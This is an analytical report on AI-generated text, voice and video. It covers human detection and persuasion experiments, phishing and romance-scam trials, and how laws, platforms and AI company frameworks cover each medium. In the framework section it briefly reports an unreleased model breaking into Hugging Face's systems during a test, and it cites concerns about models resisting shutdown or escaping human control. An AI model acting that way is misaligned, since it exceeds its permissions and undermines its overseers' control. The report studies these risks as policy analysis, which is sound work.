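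Lyu's claim that voice cloning has crossed an "indistinguishable threshold" goes slightly further than these results, because listeners still did better than chance. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* similarly reports that listeners tended to label clones as human, but that clones didn't sound more human overall than real people.

*Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 earlier studies. Accuracy was between 60% and 80% in five of them and lower in several others. Knowing the speaker may not help much, since people in one study detected a clone of a familiar professor's voice only 37% of the time. Brief training hasn't helped much either. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech But Does Not Improve Behavioral Discrimination*, it changed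 how listeners' brains responded to synthetic speech but did not make them better at telling it from real speech.

Gohsen and colleagues also tried to recreate the divided attention of social media. They cloned the voices of four well-known newsreaders and had 30 volunteers aged 20 to 36 judge the voices, sometimes while watching a stream of digits and pressing a button whenever a 3 followed a 1. Accuracy was 68% without the distraction and 66% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The volunteers then heard voices over news footage that never showed the speaker, and accuracy rose to 75%.

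This result is weak evidence that distraction does no harm. The digit task was light, and only 11 of the 30 participants found the test easier without it. Everyone did the footage test last, so practice may explain some of the improvement, though accuracy had risen only slightly between the earlier rounds. The clones came from free software that the team trained on at least an hour of each newsreader's speech, and a current commercial service might have fooled more people.

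### Video from current generators

The people in Groh and colleagues' experiments did best with video partly because the fakes had visible flaws, and newer generators produce fewer flaws. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026 to make 2,420 clips of people speaking to a camera, at a podium or in a studio. About 118 people, mostly students at technical universities, labelled muted five-second clips as real or fake. They caught 52.6% of the new fakes, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two collections made mostly by swapping or animating faces.

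The paper's subtitle, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", is an overstatement. The students called 52.6% of the fake clips fake, but only 24% of the real ones. If they had been unable to tell the difference, the two rates would have been about equal. Averaged over real and fake clips, they were right 64% of the time.

In one setting, people could not tell AI video from real video. When LTX 2.3, an open-source generator, animated a still frame from a real video, people spotted 25.2% of the resulting clips, almost exactly the rate at which they mistook real clips for AI. At the other extreme, they caught 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine. A general claim about "AI video" therefore hides large differences between tools, and a fraudster can pick the one whose clips are hardest to detect.

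Other recent tests come out in the same region:

| Test | People | Material | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?* | 973 | Silent everyday scenes from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney, mixed with real footage | 62.5% |
| Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities* | Not stated here | Historical, film and nature clips from Veo 3, LTX and Wan, mixed with real footage | 60% |
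| *FakeParts (2025)* | 80 | Real clips and clips with mostly partial alterations | 75.3% |

The last result is higher partly because some of the clips had an obvious change of visual style.

Xue and colleagues also asked people how well they expected to do. The least accurate quarter expected to get 59% right but got 45%, worse than chance. Across the sample, overconfident people were more willing to share clips they believed were real. This is a correlation, and the team asked about sharing right after asking whether the clip was AI-made, which doesn't happen on a real feed.

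AI-generated still images are probably at least as hard to detect. *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries (2023)* reports that the average accuracy of more than 3,000 people was below 50% on images and never above 60% on text or audio. Those images came from models that are now several generations old. *Can You Trust What You See? (2026)* cites a later study in which accuracy fell substantially for pictures from more advanced models, and *We are not able to identify AI-generated images (2025)* describes recent results as only slightly better than guessing.

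Detection software did no better than people on the new videos. Shykula and colleagues tested nine existing detectors, all trained on the older FaceForensics++ dataset, and scored each from 0 to 100, where 50 means guessing. One fell from 94.3 on a collection of face-swaps and animated faces to 49.8 on the new clips, where the best detector scored 69.7. This makes it less likely that detectors built for faces will catch other fakes, since these largely failed on newer videos of faces. Retraining one detector on videos from a single new generator raised its average score from 76.0 to 82.3, but using either of two other generators brought little or no improvement.

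### Does video change more minds than text?

People can be fooled about whether a recording is real without changing their views. Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) measured belief and persuasion separately in *The (Minimal) Persuasive Advantage of Political Video over Text*. They randomly assigned 7,609 Americans to watch a political clip from a set of 72, read a transcript of one or do neither. People who watched a clip were more likely than those who read a transcript to believe that the event had happened, but their attitudes changed only slightly more.

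Those were ordinary political videos from before the current generators. The few early experiments that used deepfakes mostly agree. Groh and colleagues describe one in which a faked video of a Dutch politician was no more persuasive than its words alone. In another they describe, people formed no more false memories from deepfakes than from reading the same false story. In an experiment with three false news videos, however, people rated the stories more credible as video than as text or audio.

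Text conversation has since come to rival video much more closely than transcripts did. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) assigned 5,198 people to watch an unrelated video, watch a teacher argue for three minutes that undocumented immigrants should get cheaper college tuition, or discuss the subject by text with a chatbot. On a five-point scale, the chatbot moved support by 0.36 points and the teacher by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20.

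A second experiment with 5,267 people used real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues. The advertisements did as well as the chatbot on one measure and slightly better on another. In these comparisons, one exposure to good political video was not obviously more powerful than one text chat. However, they don't isolate the effect of the medium, because the chatbot and the videos made different arguments and only the chatbot could respond to people.

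Chen and colleagues also had the chatbot introduce itself as a human to some people and as an AI to others, and it persuaded both groups equally well. People can correctly identify a machine and still be persuaded by it, so detection rates are weak evidence of which medium persuades.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on chatbot persuasion. Across three studies, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models and rated their agreement with a statement before and after. Conversations moved opinion by about 10 percentage points, compared with about 7 for a 200-word message by the same model. The effect of a conversation was 41% larger than that of a message for GPT-4o and 52% larger for GPT-4.5. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation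 remained.

Filling the conversation with facts and evidence was the most persuasive approach, ahead of storytelling and appeals to people's moral values. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a percentage point. The training and prompting that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then tested newer models against elite debaters and professional canvassers. Across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, the AI was 4.6 percentage points more persuasive than the debaters, even though they had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours each. It was 5.9 points more persuasive than the canvassers.

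The AI's advantage over human debaters seems to come from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When restricted to human length and speed, the AI only tied with the debaters, who had by then practised against it. The restriction cut checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Readers mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

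This may explain why one medium can be more believable than another but change opinions less. Unlike a page of text, a recording counts as evidence that something took place. An opinion about tuition fees depends more on arguments, and 37 claims won't fit into a 30-second video. A short film could still persuade people who would never read a long argument.

### Getting people to act

Opinions are also a poor guide to behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots urged some of 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, which required a name and email address on a separate website. In the first of two experiments, the share who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher than among people who had chatted about something neutral, and in the second it was 19.7 points higher.

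Chatbots that changed more opinions did not consistently collect more signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second, and neither differed reliably from zero. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst of the eight for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The chatbots mostly changed the opinions of people who had disagreed, but they mostly got signatures from people who already sympathised, and more arguments do little to move sympathisers to act.

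The gap between AI and people was even larger for donations. At the end of the 2026 experiments with expert persuaders, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Hackenburg and colleagues report that canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence, even though the canvassers' firm had spent seven years raising money for that charity. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. That is reassuring about politics, where an opinion has to last until election day, but much less so about fraud, because a fraudster needs the victim to pay only once.

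Phishing experiments also measure an action, clicking on a link. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested emails on 101 volunteers. Emails written entirely by AI got 54% of recipients to click, the same as emails by human experts, while generic phishing emails got 12%. In a 2025 test by Heiding and Lermen, about 11% of 108 older volunteers fell for at least one AI-written email. Neither test included voice or video, and clicking a link does not necessarily lead to a loss. The participants had also agreed to take part in research, which may have changed how carefully they read.

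Long-term trust is harder to test, but Gressel and colleagues' week-long romance-baiting trial came close to doing so. In the trial, 46% of participants complied with the AI agent's request and 18% with the human operators'. The trial was small and the request harmless, but it is the only one of these experiments that resembles the text fraud that critics describe as neglected.

### What the laboratory leaves out

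All of these experiments used people who had already agreed to watch, listen or chat. In politics, getting people to agree may be most of the difficulty. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a working chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for ordinary tasks. For eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally.

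After five weeks, only a third of those participants had encountered a mention of basic income. The team then added economic news and suggested conversation topics to the home page, and the share rose to 60%. Over the whole period, the secret arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero. In a separate group, a single open conversation about basic income moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. On a hypothetical ballot, these effects correspond to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points.

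The chatbot's failure to raise the subject explains only part of this. If the whole effect came from the 60% of participants who encountered a mention, it would be about 0.057 standard deviations among them, only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, which seems right for covert steering by a general chatbot. Participants also showed no sign of becoming more persuaded over the weeks. But the study tested only one issue, through passing remarks about basic income, so its results may not hold for other issues or for a campaign of lies.

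The same result is much less reassuring about scams, because the conditions that make laboratory persuasion look artificial in politics are fairly normal there. A romance scammer can choose when to bring up money. The victim wants to talk and comes back every day, so the scammer gets long conversations that political campaigners can't. Callers who fake an emergency get the victim's full attention.

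Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot campaign would cost $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for conventional methods. They added that conventional campaigns are much easier to expand, because a campaign can buy more advertising but can't easily get more people to chat. Nobody has published a comparable estimate of what fraudsters spend per victim when they use text, voice or video.

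A success rate can't be turned into an estimate of harm without those costs and the number of people reached. In an invented example, if 5% of people who get a cloned call pay and a gang can make 1,000 calls, it has 50 victims. If only 0.1% of people who get a written message pay but the gang can send a million, it has 1,000 victims. Text would be one-fiftieth as effective per exposure and still have twenty times as many victims, but a lab comparing the two media would rank the calls higher.

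Many participants in these experiments were also younger than the people fraudsters target. The listeners in the voice-cloning study averaged 35 years old, and nobody in the newsreader test was over 36. In Groh and colleagues' unprompted test, people in their thirties voiced suspicions about 43% of the fakes, compared with 20% for people aged 60 and over, though the age groups were small and the comparison was unplanned. Xue and colleagues found that older people were less accurate with AI video but not correspondingly less confident. Average accuracy in a young sample may therefore overestimate how well older people, whom distress callers target, detect fakes, and the overestimate is probably largest for voice.

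### How similar are the media?

The best-supported meaning of "similar severity" in these experiments is that people find cloned voices and AI video about equally hard to recognise. Averaged across real and fake clips, people were correct about 64% of the time for both the 2024 voice clones and the 2026 videos. The match is partly luck, because the videos were silent and newer, and the tasks differed. Real videos usually have sound, which gave people more to go on in the older experiments. But there is no sign that AI video is harder to detect than cloned voices.

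The experiments support the claim that text can be as persuasive as video, at least on political issues and among people who read it. This is consistent with the similar scores that Loth and colleagues' specialists gave the four media for their threat to information integrity. Video is still better at making people believe that an event occurred. That advantage matters most when someone forges a scandal in the last days of a campaign, which is the case journalists and researchers already worry about most.

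The claim that harms from text, voice and video are similarly severe is untested for fraud. No study seems to have presented the same scam in all three forms to comparable people and counted who paid. The phishing and romance-baiting trials show that machine-written text can work at least as well as text by humans, and the voice studies show that clones can pass for the real person. These findings are reasons to take both harms seriously, but they don't show how text and voice scams compare with each other or with a fake video of a celebrity selling an investment.

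The experiments are also of little use for understanding faked nudes, which do harm even when they deceive nobody. An experiment measuring victims' distress would be more relevant, but no ethics board would approve it.

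## Which media the laws, platforms and company frameworks cover

Rules about AI fakes usually leave out text, although in experiments a chatbot changed opinions about as much as a video did. AI companies' safety frameworks, by contrast, treat persuasion mainly as something that happens in conversation, but they apply only to disasters far larger than ordinary fraud in any medium.

### The EU AI Act

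The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, defines a deep fake as AI-generated or manipulated "image, audio or video content" that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. Four of the transparency duties in Article 50 concern AI-made content or conversations with AI, and they cover different media.

| Duty | Who has it | Media |
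|---|---|---|
| Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious | The system's maker | Any kind of conversation, written or spoken |
| Mark output so that software can recognise it as AI-made | The system's maker | Text, audio, images and video |
| Disclose that a deep fake is artificial | Whoever uses the system professionally | Images, audio and video |
| Disclose that AI wrote or altered a text | Whoever uses the system professionally | Only text published to inform the public on matters of public interest |

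The duty to disclose AI-written text is much narrower than the one for deep fakes. It does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it, so a newspaper can publish AI-written articles without a label. It also covers only text published to inform the public, which excludes messages from a fake girlfriend. The duty is more likely to cover the Russian-linked news site that used AI to write more articles, but an editor there might avoid it by claiming responsibility for them.

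Neither disclosure duty applies to people who use AI privately. A schoolboy who makes a nude picture of a classmate with AI therefore does not break Article 50 by leaving off a label, although he may well break his country's criminal law.

The Act sets 2 August 2026 as the starting date for all four duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027 to start marking their output. The European Parliament and national governments then had to negotiate this change. The proposal did not change the two disclosure duties. In December 2025 the Commission published a first draft of a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling to help companies and publishers comply.

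### American rules for one medium at a time

The United States has no general law on AI fakes. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish intimate pictures or videos of identifiable people without their consent. This includes "digital forgeries", which are intimate pictures or videos made with AI or other software that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such material within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act does not cover sexual audio recordings in a cloned voice or explicit stories about real people.

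The Act addresses the harm better than a labelling rule would, because labelling a picture as fake is not in itself a defence. But it bans only publishing and threatening to publish, so it doesn't cover someone who makes a fake and keeps it. It may also miss crude fakes that nobody would mistake for a photograph, however cruel.

The main federal rule on voice is a February 2024 decision by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 already restricted calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has agreed to them. The FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. The FCC has not withdrawn the ruling, but in June 2025 the Supreme Court decided that trial judges need not follow the agency's reading of the Act, so the ruling carries less weight in private lawsuits.

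The ruling gave state prosecutors another tool against mass calling, but it added little protection against distress scams, because pretending to be someone's grandson to get money was already fraud. The FCC imposed its $6 million fine for the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire under an older ban on falsifying caller ID, not under the ruling.

The federal wire fraud statute, which dates from 1952, covers schemes that use "writings, signs, signals, pictures, or sounds", so a romance scammer whose chatbot writes every message breaks it just as one who sends a forged video does. The statute does not require AI companies or messaging services to make such fraud harder.

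### China's rules for all four media

China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025 and cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. AI services must add visible or audible labels, such as a written notice at the start or end of a text, a spoken notice or sound cue in a recording, or a notice on the opening frame of a video. They must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata. Platforms have to check for the hidden labels, and if they find none but detect other signs of AI, they must tell people that the content may be synthetic. Users who post AI-made content have to declare it.

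These rules show that a government can write one law for all four media, but not that such a law reduces deception. A service may give a user unlabelled content if the user accepts responsibility and the service keeps a record for at least six months, and hidden labels disappear when somebody copies a paragraph into a chat window. Scammers can also use foreign or open-source models and ignore the rules. The European labels have the same weakness, since the people who cause most of the recorded harm have an incentive not to comply. Leaving text out of a labelling law may therefore do little harm to fraud victims.

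### Meta's rule on manipulated video

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, introduced a rule against manipulated media in January 2020. Under the rule, the company removed a video only if AI had produced it and it would mislead an average viewer into thinking someone had said words they never said. The rule did not cover cloned voices without pictures, fake photographs, or videos of people doing things they had not done.

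The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, examined the rule in a case about real footage of Joe Biden placing a sticker on his adult granddaughter's chest. Someone had looped the footage so that he seemed to touch her inappropriately. In February 2024 the Board agreed that the clip could stay up, because nobody had used AI and Biden said nothing in it. But the Board called the policy "incoherent" and objected that it focused on how a fake was made instead of the harm it could do. The Board asked Meta to cover audio, and to prefer labels to removal when a post broke no other rule.

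Meta accepted most of this. In May 2024 it began labelling AI-made video, audio and images, but not written posts, and in July 2024 it stopped removing content solely for breaking the old rule. It still removes fakes that break its other rules, such as those on fraud or voter interference. The new policy covers more media but has a weaker penalty. The labels depend on technical markers that other companies' tools leave in files, or on users disclosing that they used AI, so a cloned voice can circulate unlabelled if the tool leaves no marker and the user doesn't disclose it.

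In another case, decided in July 2024, the Oversight Board ruled on two AI-made nude images, one resembling an American public figure and the other an Indian one. Meta had added the American image to a database that automatically removes copies, but had left the Indian image up until the Board took an interest. Meta said it had relied on news reports about the American image and that there were none about the Indian one. The Board pointed out that many victims of such images are not famous, and so would have to find and report every copy themselves. The case is rare direct evidence that press coverage affects who gets protection, although it concerns only two images.

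The table compares the content rules.

| Rule | Text | Voice | Image | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU disclosure duties | Public-interest text only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU marking duty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Take It Down Act | No | No | Intimate images | Intimate videos |
| FCC ruling | No | In phone calls | No | No |
| China's labelling rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta, 2020 to 2024 | No | No | No | AI-made false speech only |
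| Meta, since 2024 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Four of the seven rules cover voice in full and a fifth rule covers only voice, so the medium is better covered than its reputation as forgotten suggests.

### OpenAI drops persuasion

Large AI companies publish frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. The frameworks classify dangers by ability, so they rarely mention media.

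The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked four categories: cybersecurity, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, model autonomy, and persuasion. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced it in April 2025, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. It no longer tracks persuasion, nor does it include persuasion in its "research categories", a second list for dangers that OpenAI wants to study further.

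Under its new framework, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path to the harm and a way to measure the ability that leads to it. The harm must be severe, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. It must also be harm that people could not cause with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to repair. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria, but did not say which ones it failed.

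The most obvious obstacle is the amount of harm required. The lowest figure that could count as "hundreds of billions" is $200 billion, more than 200 times the $893 million in AI-linked fraud losses that Americans reported in 2025. Even the Consumer Federation of America's $6.3 billion estimate would have to grow about 32-fold. The novelty requirement is easier to meet than it looks, because OpenAI counts an outcome as new if criminals could not previously have achieved it at the same scale or cost, so cheap automated romance scams might qualify. Experiments have also measured persuasion fairly well, although several of the largest came out after April 2025.

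OpenAI said it set the bar high so that "the most severe risks receive attention commensurate with their magnitude". The attention ratio rests on the same principle, but OpenAI applies it to each possible catastrophe separately. A million small frauds that together cost as much as one cyberattack would not obviously count, because none is severe on its own.

The company also reasoned that many of the challenges of AI persuasion need society-wide solutions. It listed its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, its investigations of influence operations, and its support for provenance standards and laws. Most of that list concerns politics. Provenance records are most useful for photographs, recordings and videos, which are shared as files, whereas the largest effects in the persuasion experiments came from typed conversation.

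Outsiders disagreed about how much the change mattered. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue instead of a core risk. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called it the one big change he was definitely not OK with, because covering persuasion had been a strength of the first version that rival companies' frameworks lacked. The new document still mentions social engineering, the hacker's term for tricking people, but only as a skill that a model might need to carry out a long cyberattack by itself.

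### Google adds manipulation, and OpenAI partly restores it

Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework because it was concerned that people could misuse a highly manipulative model to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. A Google representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests for this ability, including some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

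Google DeepMind (2026) later described how such a test works. Researchers first record each participant's attitude to a subject. They then randomly assign participants to a comparison group without AI, a model with no explicit instruction to steer them, or a model with one. Afterwards they record attitudes again and check whether participants act differently. They measure how well manipulation works and how readily a model attempts it. The test resembles the persuasion experiments and shows that a company can measure this danger before release.

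The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), keeps the category but labels it exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it could change beliefs and behaviour "over the course of interactions with the model" and so cause severe additional harm, compared with a world without generative AI. The framework gives no figure for "severe". Its wording fits text chats and spoken conversations. A forged video made once and posted online seems to fall outside it, as does a voice-cloned recording that a human caller plays over the phone.

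Google also introduced a lower tier in 2026 for harm that is significant but not severe. It covers weapons and models that might escape human control, but not manipulation, though the company may extend it. Leaving out manipulation probably matters more for fraud than the main threshold does, since a wave of AI-run romance scams is much more likely to cause significant harm than catastrophe. Google also argues that the risk of manipulation doesn't justify very expensive security against model theft, because manipulation does its damage relatively slowly and society can defend itself. According to the theories of attention, institutions tend to underrate slow harm, but here Google gives a practical reason for treating it differently.

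Manipulation also returned to OpenAI's documents in 2026. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, explains how it meets its obligations under California's law on advanced AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The framework lists harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The definition is again political, covering influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to sway public opinion or undermine democracy.

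This document sets a much lower threshold for harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. All the AI-linked losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025 would still fall below that threshold, even if a single incident had caused them all. OpenAI also sets out three tiers of danger for each of the other categories but none for manipulation. It says its approach is at an early stage and that monitoring how people use a model will often work better than testing the model beforehand. The argument for monitoring is reasonable for scams, because monitoring can reveal an account sending the same greeting to 500 strangers.

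OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the main document, and persuasion has not been added back to the 2025 text. In August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two events led to the decision, and both concerned hacking. OpenAI had found that its Astra model might have reached the highest level of cyber ability, and another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version.

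### What companies tell investors

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must describe in their filings the risks that a reasonable investor would care about, and they can face legal action for misleading statements. *Whose Risks Count?*, the November 2026 study of these filings, tests whether companies had warned of a type of harm before their AI was involved in it.

Its team gathered 9,001 incidents from the three main databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. A language model sorted the incidents and the filings' warnings into the same 24 types of risk. It agreed closely with a human on samples of 100 (0.92 for incidents and 0.89 for filings, where 1 is perfect agreement). For 1,901 incidents, the team had company filings from both before and after the event. In 950 of these (50%), the filings did not mention that type of risk before or after the event. In 845 (44%), they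 warned of it both before and after, and in 99 (5%), only afterwards.

The share missed differed greatly by type of harm:

| Type of harm | Share missed |
|---|---|
| System failures, such as false answers and security holes | 33% |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 42% |
| Discrimination, toxic content, privacy, employment and unsafe use | 55–64% |
| Disinformation and surveillance | 97% |

Companies do better here on fraud than on disinformation, the opposite of what one would expect if they simply worried about whatever made headlines. The 97% rests on only 64 incidents, some of which concern surveillance, but it is hard to explain by chance. When the team shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents, the companies appeared to have warned in advance of 29% of harms to society as a whole, compared with 1% in the real data.

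The team attributes this to financial incentives. A company that discriminates against customers may face lawsuits, but a false story that misleads a whole country rarely gives any one person grounds to sue. Fraud falls in between, because most of the incidents involved other people misusing the company's system, for example to run deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook, and American law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post. Companies that had not warned about fraud beforehand added a warning afterwards in 25% of cases, compared with 9% for all types of harm, which suggests that they do eventually come under pressure.

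The team did not record the medium of any incident, so these figures can't show whether companies overlook voice or text. The incidents come from databases built on news reports. The figures also leave out private companies, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, Google's owner. Almost half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole, so the share of harms that companies describe in useful detail must be well below half.

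Disclosure has nonetheless improved quickly, with the share of incidents missed falling from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Much of the gain came from broader warnings, since only 1% of incidents led a company to revise its text to mention the incident.

### Rules without figures

A large group of experts wrote the International AI Safety Report 2026 under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to Xavier's summary, the report finds that scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual imagery are already happening, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. It calls the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma", because governments that act early may lock in poor rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed to harm.

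New incident-reporting laws will do little to fill this gap. Under the AI Act, makers and professional users of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, and makers of the most powerful general models must report them to the EU's AI Office. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* points out that no one has to combine or publish those reports. California's law, and a New York law that applies from 2027, cover only a handful of leading developers and only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required reports specifically about AI. A bank that notices 500 cloned-voice frauds has no duty to tell anyone that AI was involved.

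### Reaction to a vivid event

Memorable cases speed up rule-making. The FCC issued its ruling 18 days after the fake Biden calls. But it had opened an inquiry into AI and unwanted calls in November 2023, two months before the fake calls, so they explain how quickly it ruled better than why it took up the subject.

The Take It Down Act also grew out of particular cases. In 2023 a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, made and shared fake nudes of her. Her family struggled for months to get the pictures off Snapchat, and Senator Ted Cruz introduced the bill in 2024 after hearing her story. As with the school fakes in Westfield, the victim was not famous, and her family's campaigning drew attention to the case.

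The same thing has happened with text. After families sued over suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots, California passed a law in October 2025 requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who mention suicide, and to remind users they know to be children that they are talking to a machine. Nobody has passed a comparable law on AI-written romance scams, which have far more victims, though few of them speak publicly.

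Events explain much less well which media the rules cover. The most notorious political fake before Meta's 2020 rule was a May 2019 clip of the American politician Nancy Pelosi, slowed down so that she sounded drunk. Its maker used ordinary editing, so the new rule did not cover it. No single event explains the EU's definition either, which dates from the Commission's first proposal in April 2021.

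### Free speech and other legal limits

American courts protect most false statements about politics, and a law against misleading text would also cover newspapers, novels and ordinary arguments. This probably discourages rules on political text. But the protection extends to other media too. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law that covered only deceptive audio and visual election content. Free speech therefore can't fully explain why American lawmakers have regulated forged video but not forged text.

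Constitutional protection of speech explains even less about fraud, because it does not cover lies told to steal money. Lawmakers could impose duties on companies whose chatbots write scam messages, and this would not forbid anyone's opinions.

The European text duty is the best evidence for this explanation. Its exemption for text under editorial control protects publishers and makes the duty much narrower than the one for deep fakes, where satire and art only get lighter disclosure requirements. China, where the state has far more power over what people publish, has no such exemption and covers every medium. This contrast fits the explanation, but China differs from Europe in so many ways that one comparison proves little.

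### Ease of definition

The texts of the content rules support this explanation best. A forged picture, recording or video can be compared with a real person's face, body or voice. A message from an invented girlfriend doesn't resemble any real person's message, so asking whether it is "authentic" hardly makes sense. The European definition of a deep fake depends on resemblance to something that exists, and the Take It Down Act requires an identifiable person.

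Regulators also reuse definitions they already have. The FCC could act within weeks because Congress had written "artificial or prerecorded voice" into law in 1991, long before voice cloning. The phrase "intimate visual depiction" in the Take It Down Act comes from a 2022 federal law that let victims sue over real pictures. Rules take longer for harms that don't resemble an existing offence.

Machine-written text can be defined, however, and the EU's marking duty and China's labelling rules both cover it in a few words. It is harder for an official to prove that a machine wrote a particular paragraph, because text carries few traces of its origin and people edit it. An honest writer may also face a false accusation. A rule for text therefore works better when it applies to the company running the model, which has the records, than when it applies to the person who sends the message.

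None of the three explanations accounts well for the company frameworks. No public scandal preceded OpenAI's removal of persuasion or Google's addition of manipulation, and free-speech law doesn't stop a company from testing its own model. Measurement is difficult, but Google has found a way to do it. OpenAI's documents suggest two simpler causes. Its threshold for severe harm excluded persuasion in 2025, and legal obligations helped bring manipulation back in 2026. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among the four risks that makers of the most powerful models must assess. Google added manipulation two months later, which may be a coincidence, but OpenAI says it wrote its 2026 document to satisfy the law.
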